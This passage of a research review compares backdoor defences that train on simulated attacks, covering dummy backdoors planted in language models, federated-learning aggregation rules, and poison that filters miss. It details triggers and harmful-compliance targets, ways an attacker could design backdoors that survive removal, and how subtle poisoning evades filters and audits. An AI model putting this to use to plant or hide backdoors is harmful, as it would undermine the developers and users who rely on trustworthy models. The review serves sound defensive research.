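CROW trains the model to keep its activations consistent from one layer to the next. BEEAR searches for an internal change that produces harmful answers, then trains the model to stay safe despite it. BEEAR did well against the inserted string but left the model almost useless.

On Mistral, utility fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 when the defender used the dummy backdoor to treat a finished model. There was no such loss when the defender used it during training. This may be because the training run also included 20,000 ordinary examples, which the treatment of a finished model did not.

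The method also worked against three hidden backdoors at once, against a trigger split into two parts, and on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In all these tests, the attack success rate ended at about 4% or less. Each result comes from a single run, and most use the same 99 prompts.

The results for writing styles are harder to interpret. In one test, the researchers rewrote harmful requests in a biblical style and gave them to a Llama model whose only backdoor responded to a random string. The model failed to refuse 86% of them, compared with 5% of the original requests, so the style got past its refusals without a backdoor planted for it. The same effect may explain some of the Shakespearean backdoor's apparent success. In that case, the defence worked partly by teaching the model to refuse rewritten requests.

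### When the trigger still has an effect

A trigger can still cause harm when the attack success rate is low. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes the risk of trigger shifting, in which a defence redirects the trigger to another wrong answer instead of neutralising it. A standard measure that counts only the attacker's chosen answer would not detect this.

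The problem matters particularly for Locphylax, because its first stage deliberately shifts the hidden trigger. If recovery failed and the model kept replying "What can I say", the attack success rate would still be low. The paper's examples show correct answers after recovery, but the main table gives accuracy only for inputs without a trigger.

Iwahana and colleagues have stronger evidence from school mathematics problems, where the backdoor made the model give wrong answers. Removing the backdoor raised Llama's accuracy with the hidden trigger from 2% to 70.5%, close to the 72% without a trigger. After removal, Mistral also answered about equally well with and without the trigger, but its accuracy on ordinary problems fell from 53.5% to 45.5%.

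### Comparison with plain fine-tuning

Training the model further on clean data takes less work, and in some early tests it was enough. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors that made models of 1.3 billion to 6 billion parameters misclassify text. However long the attacker had trained, about 500 steps of training on ordinary web text removed the backdoors, compared with the 400,000 steps used for pre-training.

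Lin and colleagues' results are much less encouraging. On Mistral, fine-tuning on clean data reduced the one-word trigger's success rate to 1.6%, but the Shakespeare passage still worked every time. On Llama and Qwen, fine-tuning barely helped against any trigger. The two studies differ in their models, attacks and training data, so it is unclear why fine-tuning worked in one and not the other, and an operator cannot assume that it will work on a given model.

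Iwahana and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on general clean data. Their closest comparison is training on harmful requests paired with refusals, which left the inserted string working 58% of the time. The comparison shows that adding the dummy trigger helps, but not that planting the backdoor first is necessary. Training the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" without the planting phase would directly measure what planting contributes, but neither paper reports this test.

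A defence's effect on ordinary performance should also be measured on clean models, because a defender who doesn't know whether a model is poisoned will often treat a clean one. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, ran eight defences on image classifiers with a backdoor and on nearly identical ones without a working backdoor. Seven of the eight reduced the accuracy of the clean models too, by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined most of them. The accuracy a poisoned model loses therefore can't be attributed entirely to the removal of its backdoor. Lin and colleagues report results only for poisoned models, as do Iwahana and colleagues.

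### When the planted backdoor does something different

The form of the dummy trigger made little difference. When Iwahana and colleagues replaced "BadMagic" with a biblical style or a grammatical structure, the hidden backdoors worked at most about 6% of the time after removal.

It mattered much more whether the dummy backdoor had the same purpose as the hidden one. In one test, the dummy backdoor made the model begin its answers with the insult "You are stupid", while the hidden one made it comply with harmful requests. Removing the dummy backdoor reduced the hidden one's success rate from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, but had no effect on Mistral. The defender therefore has to guess what the attacker wants. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different purposes, but a language model can produce so many kinds of output that no set could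 cover them all.

Locphylax seems to contradict this result. Its planted reply is unrelated to harmful requests, yet the method removed backdoors that made models comply with them. Its clustering loss and second planted trigger may overwrite unknown backdoors more completely. The data may also matter. Lin and colleagues give the defender a clean subset of the training data, so recovery can train the model on correct answers for the task under attack. In the test with the insult, the removal data contained only normal answers to harmless prompts, so it had no examples of refusing harmful ones. No published experiment separates these explanations. If the data are the main reason, Locphylax also depends on some knowledge of the attacker's purpose.

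### An independent test with eight backdoors

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested the shared assumption more directly. They worked with six models from three families, each with up to eight backdoors, and removed one at a time to see what happened to the others. The backdoors came in four pairs:

- switching to French or German;
- writing something positive or negative;
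- writing entirely in capitals or in lower case;
- writing a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

To remove a backdoor, the team trained the model for 20 steps on web text, inserting the trigger in 1% of the examples and leaving the text after it unchanged. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost intact. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers removed none of the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the transfer.

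The fixed sentences were the clearest exception. In all the models, they almost always survived the removal of other types of backdoor. Removing a different kind of backdoor might therefore do little to stop an attacker who wants one particular output, such as a link to a malicious website. But planted backdoors did remove the insult and the "Aha" in the earlier experiments, which were also fixed outputs. In the test with the insult, the planted backdoor had the same purpose as the hidden one, and Locphylax has an additional overwriting stage.

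Bouger and colleagues also measured how much each removal changed every component of the model on prompts with a given trigger. Let dᵢ be the list of these changes for removal i. The distance between two removals is

CASD = ‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. For each backdoor, the researchers used its own removal as the reference. The closer another removal came to this reference, the less the backdoor worked. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average rank correlation between distance and attack success was 0.93, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. The backdoor usually kept working until the distance fell below a threshold, then failed quickly.

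This correlation is partly built into the measure. If training stops a model from reacting to a trigger, its activations on prompts with that trigger will resemble those of a model whose developers removed the backdoor directly. The transfer is stronger evidence for shared mechanisms than the correlation is.

The transfer also occurred between stages of training. In the Gaperon models, the language backdoors were planted during pre-training, and the researchers added the others later. In the eight-billion-parameter model, removing the later lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors. This matters for defenders who plant their own backdoor long after the attacker has planted one.

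In the main tests, however, every trigger consisted of three rare words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore that pattern rather than backdoors in general. In one extra test, they used ten owl emojis as the trigger for the positive backdoor. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji backdoor. They did not test their proposal to plant backdoors as a defence, since all the backdoors they removed were already in the model.

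An attacker could also try to avoid the shared mechanism. Bouger and colleagues suggest that an attacker could design a backdoor whose internal changes are far from those of common removals, and Iwahana and colleagues describe a similar attack, though neither team tried it. The attacker would not know the defender's exact trigger, but could plant and remove typical dummy backdoors on its own copy of the model until it found a hidden backdoor that survived.

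### Using planted backdoors to find the mechanism

Other researchers use planted backdoors to locate the parts of a model that store hidden ones. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) first examined which parameters of a poisoned Llama-2-7B model the backdoor depended on. The backdoor still worked after they undid the changes that poisoning had made to the attention heads. It disappeared when they undid the changes to the MLP layers, which process each word's representation separately, in at least 12 consecutive blocks of the model. Four to six blocks were enough if they also undid the changes to attention.

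Li and Kim conclude that the model stores many copies of the link between trigger and behaviour in its MLP layers, while attention mainly amplifies the trigger. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' tests, in which attention heads were important, because a head can carry a necessary signal without storing the response. With many copies stored, a defence that clears only part of the model may leave a working backdoor.

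Their own defence makes several pairs of models from the suspicious one. Both members of a pair train on the same clean data, and one also learns a planted backdoor. The difference between their parameters,

Δᵢ = θᵢ(backdoor) − θᵢ(clean),

isolates the effect of planted backdoor i. The defender looks for components that change consistently across pairs with different triggers and responses, removes or resets those components in the suspicious model, and repairs any damage with light fine-tuning.

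*Plato's Form* (2026) presents a related method, ProtoPurify. It combines pairs of clean and poisoned models into a "prototype" of a backdoor and suppresses the parts of a suspicious model that match it. In tests on clean models, it preserved ordinary performance because little in them matched the prototype. Both methods still depend on the planted backdoors resembling the hidden one, but they use more varied examples than a single dummy backdoor provides.

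## When the real attack differs from the simulated one

All these defences depend on the real attack resembling the simulated one. A mismatch is any difference between the two. The real attacker may use a different trigger, target label or method. There may be more attackers, or more variation in the honest clients' data, than the defender planned for. An attacker may also study the defence and change the attack to get past it.

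Measuring how much a mismatch weakens a defence requires three results for the same attack: one with no defence, one with a defence trained on that attack, and one with a defence trained on a different attack. The difference between the last two results is the effect of the mismatch.

### A trigger in a new place

Wan and Chen trained their aggregation rule on one trigger and tested the rule on altered versions of that trigger. The original was four red bars, each one pixel high and three pixels wide, in two columns at the top left of the picture. In the tests, the attackers shifted the pattern down or to the right, or widened the gap between the bars.

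The rule still stopped the backdoor with one or two attackers among ten clients but became unreliable with three or four. Wan and Chen attribute this to the encoders having learned where in an update the original trigger leaves its traces. A trigger in the top right corner may leave different traces, which the encoders can treat as ordinary variation. A single client with such traces still stands out from the other nine, but when four clients have them, the rule cannot distinguish attackers from honest clients whose photographs happen to have an object in that corner.

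The rule starts by scoring each client on its similarity to the median of all updates. A larger group of attackers pulls that median further towards its own updates, which probably adds to the problem.

The tests were also easier than they look, because the backdoor generally became weaker as the trigger moved away from the corner. A low attack success rate for a distant trigger is therefore partly due to the weaker backdoor. Geiping and colleagues found a similar weakness in image classifiers, where training on simulated poison with noise patches gave little protection against a logo.

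### Lowering c for unfamiliar attacks

Wan and Chen advise operators to lower c, the constant that turns differences in score into differences in weight, when attackers may behave differently from those in the simulation. The advice follows from a bound on the rule's error. Suppose every score is within δ of its ideal value, which is +1 for honest clients and −1 for attackers. With n clients, m of them malicious, the distance between the rule's output and the true honest average is at most

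max( e^(cδ) − 1, n/(n − m) · e^(cδ) · e^(−2c) ) × the size of the largest update that keeps its weight.

At the usual setting of c = 10, if the scores are within 0.01 of the ideal, the error is at most about 11% of the largest update. An unfamiliar attack makes the scores less accurate. If they are off by 0.1, the limit on the error rises to 172%, which offers no protection. With c = 2 and three attackers among ten clients, scores that are off by 0.1 give a limit of 22%. At c = 0, the rule becomes a plain average.

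A lower c mainly protects honest clients. Suppose three of ten clients are attackers using a trigger that the encoders do not recognise, so they score 0.95 like most honest clients, while one honest client with unusual data scores 0.70. With c = 10, the rule removes the unusual client, and the attackers hold a third of the remaining weight. With c = 2, the unusual client stays and the attackers hold 31%. They would hold 30% in a plain average, so the attack gets through in all three cases.

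Lowering c also weakens the defence against attacks that the encoders do recognise. If the three attackers score 0.80 and the seven honest clients score 0.95, the rule removes all three attackers at c = 10, but at c = 2 they keep 24% of the weight. Wan and Chen based their advice on the bound and did not test it against a new attack. An operator who follows the advice will lose fewer honest clients but should not expect the lower setting to stop an unfamiliar backdoor.

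### An unknown trigger or target label

The meta-Stackelberg defence does not inspect individual updates, but the server needs images containing the trigger to judge whether its settings work, which is a problem when the trigger is new. In the test with an unknown trigger, Li and colleagues trained the defence on triggers from a generative model, and the real backdoor still worked nearly 50% of the time at the end of training.

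The reward formula explains how this can happen. The defender's reward is −½M + ½B, where M is the loss on ordinary images and B is the loss on triggered images when the attacker's label counts as correct. Suppose M is 0.8 under loose settings and 1.0 under strict ones. Suppose also that, for the real trigger, B is 0.1 under loose settings, because the backdoor works, and 2.5 under strict ones.

| Trigger used to estimate the reward | Reward, loose settings | Reward, strict settings |
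|---|---|---|
| The real one | −0.35 | 0.75 |
| A generated one that the model ignores | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| A reconstructed one that partly works (B = 0.5 under loose settings) | −0.15 | 0.75 |

With the generated trigger, B is 2.5 at every setting, so the only effect of strict settings that the defender measures is lower ordinary accuracy. It therefore loosens the settings while the real backdoor grows.

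Reconstructing the trigger from the global model during real training corrects this error. The reconstructed pattern only has to set off the backdoor often enough for the reward to favour strict settings again, as in the last row of the table, so it need not match the attacker's exactly. In the experiments, reconstruction removed most of the backdoor's effect. The server can find the pattern only after the backdoor has begun to form, so some poison gets through before it can react.

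The attacks in this test also differed in which classes of images they targeted. The generated triggers were meant to change the label of images from every class, whereas Li and colleagues describe the fixed pattern as changing only the label of aeroplanes, to trucks. This difference may explain some of the lost protection.

The defence was unstable when the defender knew the trigger but not the target label, even though the simulation covered all ten CIFAR-10 classes, including the real target. A defender can therefore simulate the right attack and still fail if it cannot tell during real training which simulated attack it is facing.

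### A different method of attack

Li and colleagues compared policies trained on two kinds of simulated attacker. Meta-RL, trained only on attacks that follow a fixed method, did badly against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, as described earlier. The full version of the defence was trained on attackers that learn. It adapted quickly when the real attacker used LMP, a fixed method missing from the simulation, and did only slightly worse than a policy whose simulation had included LMP. The results for IPM were similar.

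Defences trained against attackers that learn therefore also protected against fixed attack methods, but the reverse did not hold. This is plausible because a fixed method applies the same formula whatever the server does, so a defence can do well with settings that happen to defeat that formula. An attacker that learns will look for the weakness in those settings, and the defender has to remove it to improve its reward.

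Li and colleagues also tested the full version on MNIST against two more attackers that were not in the simulation. Accuracy was 86.9% against a version of LMP that has access to the honest clients' updates in every round, and 87.2% against a trained attacker that controls one number per round. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 86.5%, against the simulated attacker, which controls three numbers per round. The one-number attacker can do nothing that the three-number attacker could not, so its result confirms that the defence can handle a weaker attacker of the same kind, but does not show what happens with an attacker that has new options.

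The full version held the success rate of the single-pattern backdoor attack on MNIST to 0.9%, compared with 42.5% for CRFL and 82.6% for Krum. The simulation included neither this attack nor the distributed one, but the simulated attackers used the same trigger pieces as the distributed attack. The tests therefore changed the attack methods but not the trigger, and a real attacker would probably change both.

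Wan and Chen's tests let us calculate directly how much a mismatch weakens the defence. They trained one version of their rule on the omniscient attack, in which attackers reverse the sign of their updates, and tested it on the CIFAR-10 backdoor. The table shows the attack success rate for different numbers of attackers among ten clients.

| Rule trained on | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers | Average |
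|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (plain mean) | 57.4% | 81.9% | 86.0% | 91.0% | 79.1% |
| Omniscient attack | 8.7% | 10.1% | 9.4% | 34.2% | 15.6% |
| The same backdoor | 6.8% | 5.6% | 6.3% | 13.0% | 7.9% |

Training on the same backdoor lowered the average success rate by 71 percentage points. Training on the omniscient attack lowered it by 63 points, or 89% as much. With four attackers, training on the omniscient attack achieved 73% of the reduction from training on the same backdoor.

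Protection also carried over in the other direction. A rule trained on the backdoor kept accuracy at 66.5% on average under the omniscient attack, compared with 68.9% for a rule trained on that attack. The difference was again largest with four attackers, when accuracy was 59.8% and 66.6% respectively.

A rule can cope with an entirely different method of attack but have trouble with a shifted trigger. According to Wan and Chen, reversing an update changes every number in it, so the encoders learn to attend to all of them, including those that a backdoor changes. Training on a single trigger teaches them to concentrate on a few places. How well a rule copes with the real attack depends on whether the simulated one affects the same parts of the model, and attacks that look unrelated may do so.

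### Different clients and different data

Wan and Chen also applied the rule they had trained with ten clients to a system with 100, and the rule they had trained on CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. In both cases, the rule worked better when a smaller share of the clients was malicious. A different number of attackers can therefore be a mismatch in its own right, and having more attackers also makes other mismatches more harmful.

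How much honest clients differ is just as important. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) retested three existing defences under harder conditions. One was FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients that deviate too far from the prediction. FLDetector is not trained on simulated attacks, but like defences that are, it has difficulty telling malicious updates from honest variation. On slightly disturbed versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it found every malicious client and accused no honest one. On FEMNIST, which has thousands of writers, they found that it missed every malicious client. The honest updates differed more from each other there, so the malicious ones did not stand out.

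A simulation that divides one tidy dataset among ten clients may underestimate this variation. The defence then learns a narrow range of honest behaviour and will perform better in the simulation than in real use. However, Lyu and colleagues trained FLBuff only on equally divided data, and it still stopped backdoors in five unequal divisions.

### An attacker who responds

Some attackers can obtain the defence or build a copy of it. As described earlier, attackers with access to the MNTD meta-classifier always evaded it. Training against attackers that learn is meant to prevent such evasion, but the test result depends on whether the attacker or the defence adapts last.

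In the theory behind the meta-Stackelberg defence, the attacker responds to the server's adapted policy. The experiments were easier for the defender. The trained attackers learned their strategies against the starting policy, before real training began, and kept them while the server adapted its policy for 50 or 100 rounds. These strategies take the current model into account, so the attackers' actions could still change from round to round. In the tests of AdaAggRL, the defender also trained last.

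The standard defences faced a harder test. Krum, for example, does not adapt, so an attacker trained against it faced the defence it had prepared for and defeated it by a large margin. Part of the meta-Stackelberg defence's advantage may therefore come from changing after the attacker had finished learning. That advantage is real if attackers cannot practise during training, but an attacker that takes part in many rounds, or in several training runs by the same company, could keep learning too.

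### A mathematical bound on the loss

Li and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect good results against unfamiliar attacks. Their Proposition 1 limits how far the defender's reward under a new attack can differ from its average reward under m simulated ones. For a fixed policy ψ,

|V_new(ψ) − V_sim(ψ)| ≤ (2ηG²/m) Σᵢ TV(d_new, dᵢ) + [(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ)] · TV(d_new, d̄).

V_new and V_sim are the rewards after adaptation, η is the size of the adaptation step, G is an upper limit on the gradients, and H is the number of rounds. The discount γ makes later rounds count slightly less. Each dᵢ describes how likely each possible course of training is under attack i, leaving out the defender's own choices, and d̄ is the average of the dᵢ.

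TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the new attack is close to the simulated ones, both terms are small and the defence should work about as well as it did in the simulation.

Small differences add up over many rounds, and the Bhattacharyya coefficient makes this easy to calculate. It measures the overlap of two distributions p and q as the sum of √(pq) over all outcomes, so it is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no outcomes in common. If the rounds are independent, the coefficient for all of them together is the product of the coefficients for each round.

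Suppose two attacks overlap by 0.95 in each round, which most people would call very similar. Li and colleagues simulated 200 rounds per attack on MNIST, and over 200 rounds the overlap is

0.95^200 ≈ 0.00004.

The total variation distance is always at least 1 minus the overlap, so here it is at least 0.9999. The same bound holds when each round depends on earlier ones, as in real training, provided the overlap in each round is at most 0.95 regardless of what happened before.

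The bound then gives almost no information. With γ = 0.99 and 200 rounds, the last distance is multiplied by about 87. If the reward in each round is between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is also about 87. The bound therefore allows the defence to fall from a perfect result to the worst possible one, even before the other term is added. To keep the overlap at 0.95 over 200 rounds, the attacks would have to overlap by about 0.9997 in every round.

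Total variation is a poor measure here because it reflects how easily an observer could tell two attacks apart, not how differently they affect the model. For example, if one IPM attacker sends −2 times the average honest update and another sends −2.01 times, they never send the same update given the same honest updates, so the distance is 1 from the first round. Yet a defence that stops one will almost certainly stop the other. The proposition also assumes that each attack follows a fixed policy, so it does not cover an attacker who responds to the defence.

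The defence can still succeed against new attacks, as the experiments with LMP and IPM show. These experiments are better evidence of that than the proposition. A more useful bound would have to compare the damage that attacks do under the same settings.

### Poison that filters miss even without a mismatch

A better simulation would help in all these cases, but it does not help against every attack. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) describes poison that defenders could not reliably filter out even when they knew exactly how the attackers had made it. The poisoned examples look like ordinary, short answers to ordinary questions. A language model trained on them becomes biased in favour of a target the attacker has chosen, which in the main tests was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.

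The team tested 11 treatments of the training data, one of which was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random:

- **Word frequencies:** two filters looked for words that were unusually common. One compared the data with ordinary text, and the other with a clean version of the same dataset.
- **A language model as judge:** one version looked for suspicious themes without knowing about the attack. The other received the target, a description of the method and some examples.
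- **Paraphrasing:** another language model rewrote every answer.
- **Unusual examples:** four established methods turned each example into a list of numbers and looked for outliers or suspicious groups.
- **A trained classifier:** a four-billion-parameter model learned from real examples of the poison for all four targets, as well as clean examples.

The word filters and judges caught less than 6% of the poison. For the word filters, this is no better than chance, since the team had set the basic version to flag about 5% of ordinary text. The filters worked on other attacks. They removed every poisoned example from an older backdoor dataset with a visible trigger word, and the informed judge caught every poisoned example in several more subtle attacks.

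The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, after training on the treated data, named the target when asked for its favourite religion, country or similar.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
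| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of ten points may be due to chance. Paraphrasing and the trained classifier clearly helped in some cases, but neither worked for all four targets.

The classifier is the most relevant test for defences trained on pseudo-attacks because it was trained on real poison from the same attack, which is better training data than any simulation could provide. It still picked the right category out of five only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Each example seems to carry too little evidence for a filter to use, but the evidence may add up over thousands of examples. Draganov and colleagues recommend examining the dataset as a whole, checking where it came from and auditing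 the model after training.

Their audits only partly worked. Direct questions raised suspicion about every model with the ordinary form of the attack, but also about 30% of clean models. When the attitude appeared only in response to a trigger, direct questions did much worse, and so did a second type of audit, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either case.

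The attack is limited because its success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents. In the main tests, the whole dataset was poisoned, and in the version with a trigger, half of it was. The attack therefore mainly threatens a company that takes a complete fine-tuning dataset from someone else, and less so one that collects text from millions of web pages.

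Earlier work had shown that training data may change a model's behaviour while containing little that a filter could detect. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on strings of random numbers could pick up a preference for owls from the model that generated them. That effect nearly disappeared when the two models came from different families, whereas Draganov and colleagues found that their poison usually transferred between families. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on insecure code could make it broadly misaligned, so a filter that checks only for openly harmful opinions could miss the cause.

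### How to test for mismatch

Published tests are often too easy to reveal much about mismatch. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning. About 30% used only MNIST, and about 40% relied on simple attacks such as random noise, label flipping or sign flipping. Around half gave all clients the same mix of data. Only 24% tested systems with very many clients, a few of which take part in each round, and only 4% measured how well the model worked for individual clients.

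The choice of test dataset can reverse a conclusion about a defence. *Decoding FL Defenses* tested a server that used the trimmed mean against an attack by 20% of its clients. The attack lowered accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. Someone who tested only on MNIST would have concluded that the trimmed mean was enough.

Results are also hard to compare. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *BackFed*, a set of standard tests for backdoors in federated learning, and found that papers differ in how many attackers there are, how often they take part and how much the clients' data vary. Some papers let the attackers share one dataset, which makes a large difference to certain attacks. The team also found programming errors. The published code for an attack called A3FL allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became much weaker once the team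 corrected this. A defence trained on simulated attacks with such errors may also learn to recognise signs that no working attack would leave.

A test for mismatch needs several things that ordinary tests often lack.

Researchers should keep at least one attack out of both the simulation and every decision about the defence's settings. Wan and Chen, for instance, chose c and the cutoff by checking how well the rule found attackers in separate runs of the simulated attacks, which is reasonable but fits the settings to those attacks too. The held-out attack should differ in more than strength. A restricted version of a simulated attacker is too similar, and so is a new backdoor method with a familiar trigger. It is useful to change one feature at a time, to see which difference weakens the defence, and also to change several at once, which is closer to what a real attacker would do.

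**Adaptive attackers.** Khan and colleagues recommend testing a defence against attacks designed for it, as well as the strongest published ones. If the defence keeps learning, the attacker should be able to practise against the adapted version and to delay the attack. In BackFed, backdoor attacks start after the model has converged and continue for 300 rounds. The server then trains for another 300 rounds without an attack to test how long the backdoor lasts. On this schedule, the attack would begin long after the meta-Stackelberg server had stopped adapting.

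**Realistic numbers of attackers.** Many papers make 20% of the clients malicious, and BackFed uses 10%. Those shares are plausible for a group of ten hospitals in which one or two have been hacked, but in a system with hundreds of thousands of phones, the attacker would need to control tens of thousands of them. Khan and colleagues attacked a language model trained on posts by 342,477 Stack Overflow users, and under realistic conditions the attack had no effect even on plain averaging. Wan and Chen's rule fails when three or four clients in ten are attackers, so that failure matters to a small group of organisations but hardly to a phone company.

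Having few attackers can also make defence harder. If 0.1% of the clients are malicious and the server selects 50 per round, only about one round in 20 includes an attacker. A policy that adapts for 100 rounds would encounter the attack in about five of them. Defences that rely on a client's history have a similar problem. In the Stack Overflow test, the server selected 50 clients in each of 1,500 rounds, so at least 78% of the users never took part and few came back often enough to build a record. FLDetector could not work under these conditions, and two of AdaAggRL's four warning signs would usually be missing.

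BackFed assumes that the server has no clean data, because holding such data conflicts with the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. Under that assumption, Wan and Chen could not have run their simulation on the CIFAR-10 test set. A fair test of a defence trained on pseudo-attacks would give the server only public data, or data it could realistically obtain, and would report how much less protection this gives than training with a sample of the clients' own data.

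## Covering several attack types with one set of pseudo-attacks

A defender who cannot predict the next attack may want to simulate as many types as possible, but different attacks can call for different responses, and a defence trained on all of them may have to compromise. Wan and Chen tested this by training one version of their aggregation rule only on the CIFAR-10 backdoor, one only on the omniscient attack, and a third on both.

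### Training on two attacks at once

The first two columns of figures give the attack success rate under the backdoor attack, and the last two give accuracy under the omniscient attack. The averages cover one to four attackers among ten clients.

| Rule trained on | Backdoor success, average | Backdoor success, 4 attackers | Omniscient accuracy, average | Omniscient accuracy, 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
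| Backdoor | 7.94% | 13.03% | 66.53% | 59.78% |
| Omniscient attack | 15.62% | 34.23% | 68.87% | 66.59% |
| Both | 16.70% | 38.02% | 62.68% | 44.73% |

The version trained on both attacks did worst in every column. It was trained on the same backdoor that the attackers used, yet it was no better at stopping it than the version trained without a backdoor. This drop in performance appeared only with larger groups of attackers. With one or two attackers, all three versions kept the backdoor's success rate to about 10% or less, and their accuracy under the omniscient attack differed by at most half a percentage point. The mixed version was still much better against the backdoor than the best fixed rule in the comparison, FoolsGold, under which the backdoor succeeded 41.52% of the time.

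Training on one attack can help against another that disturbs the same parameters. However, Wan and Chen suggest that mixing the two in training may make the encoders worse at identifying which parameters matter. Changes that help to detect one attack can also cause false alarms under the other, so the encoders become less likely to flag anyone as malicious.

Caution weakens the defence when there are many attackers. Suppose four of ten clients reverse the signs of their updates, and the six honest clients score 0.95. If the encoders give the attackers 0.80, the rule removes them, and the global model moves about 87% as far as it should. If more cautious encoders give them 0.90, the attackers stay in and receive 29% of the weight. Their reversed updates cancel honest updates of about the same weight, so the model moves only about 42% as far as it should.

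This account is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The figures are averages of three runs, with no measure of variation between them. Two runs at about 62% accuracy and one at 10% would produce the 44.73% in the table, so the weakness might be occasional failure rather than consistent caution. All three versions also used the same small two-layer encoders. Larger encoders might learn both attacks without a compromise, but Wan and Chen did not test any.

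### When two attacks happen together

A server may also face several attackers with different aims at the same time. Li and colleagues tested their learned policy on CIFAR-10 against two such combinations, each pairing an untargeted attack with a backdoor attack. The table gives accuracy, then the backdoor's success rate.

| Defence | IPM and single-pattern backdoor | LMP and distributed backdoor |
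|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 31.0% / 82.2% | 11.2% / 18.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 64.2% / 100% | 64.4% / 73.1% |
| FLTrust | 69.1% / 100% | 70.1% / 76.2% |
| Norm clipping + median | 51.0% / 57.8% | 48.4% / 63.4% |
| FLTrust + neuron clipping | 68.2% / 2.7% | 60.3% / 84.2% |
| Learned policy | 69.5% / 0.3% | 69.3% / 21.4% |

Against the first combination, FLTrust with neuron clipping was nearly as good as the learned policy. Against the second, only the learned policy kept accuracy high and the backdoor's success rate low.

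The policy's attack domain included all four attacks, but training used only one at a time, so every combination was new. The result is good evidence that a defender need not simulate every combination of known attacks, which matters because ten methods already make 45 pairs. It does not show how the policy would perform against two unfamiliar attacks at once.

The combinations were also no harder for the policy to defend against than the backdoors alone. The distributed backdoor succeeded 28.4% of the time by itself and 21.4% of the time alongside LMP. This may be partly because attackers with different aims interfere with each other. Under plain averaging, adding LMP reduced the distributed backdoor's success rate from 78.2% to 18.2%, because a model ruined by LMP also responds unreliably to the trigger. Blocking only one of two attackers can therefore help the other. When FLTrust stopped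 LMP, accuracy recovered to 70.1%, but the backdoor's success rate rose back to 76.2%.

The policy may have avoided the losses of Wan and Chen's mixed version because it has separate settings for different kinds of damage and keeps adapting during real training, whereas their encoders stay fixed. Li and colleagues did not measure how much each feature contributed.

### Choosing among fixed rules

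A server can also prepare for several attacks by keeping several defences and choosing between them in each round. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed two such hybrids in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, neither of which trains on pseudo-attacks. In one, the server tries every defence on the current updates and applies the result that gives the lowest loss on a trusted dataset of 100 examples. The other needs no trusted data. It passes the results of all the defences to FreqFed, a defence that groups similar updates and averages the largest group.

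The researchers tested the rules with 30 clients on three tasks and found that every rule used on its own had a weakness. FreqFed withstood IPM and a backdoor attack called Neurotoxin separately, but when half the attackers used each method, its grouping step failed and performance fell sharply. Both hybrids held up against this combination and against attackers who switched methods between rounds. Combining attacks did not always make them stronger. Neurotoxin alone did more damage to a rule called Balance than Neurotoxin combined with either of two other attacks.

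Yue and colleagues define damage as the change in test accuracy, so their results are weaker evidence about backdoors, which can succeed without changing accuracy. For the same reason, choosing a rule by its loss on clean data can favour one that lets a backdoor through. The hybrids also take longer to combine the updates. On CIFAR-10, they needed 1.33 and 1.57 seconds, compared with 0.25 to 0.41 seconds for three of the single rules, although a server could run the rules in parallel.

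A server with many rules to choose from can still lack one that stops a new attack. The same researchers then designed an attack, TrapSetter, on their own hybrids. The attacker estimates where honest training would take the model, searches nearby for parameters that classify badly, and sends updates that steer the model there. Against the hybrid with trusted data, TrapSetter did 5 to 15 percentage points more damage than earlier attacks when 30% to 50% of the clients were malicious.

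### Adding learning attackers to the list

Li and colleagues compared three attack domains for training their policy. They trained meta-RL on fixed attacks, meta-SG (the full version) on attackers that learn, and meta-SG+ on both. The meta-SG+ domain contained clean training, IPM, LMP, the two fixed backdoors, and learning attackers with either aim.

Meta-SG+ did slightly better than meta-SG against IPM and LMP, but meta-SG did best against a learning attacker that tried to lower accuracy. A wider domain therefore brought a small gain against the added attacks and some loss against the others. Wan and Chen's results show the same pattern much more strongly.

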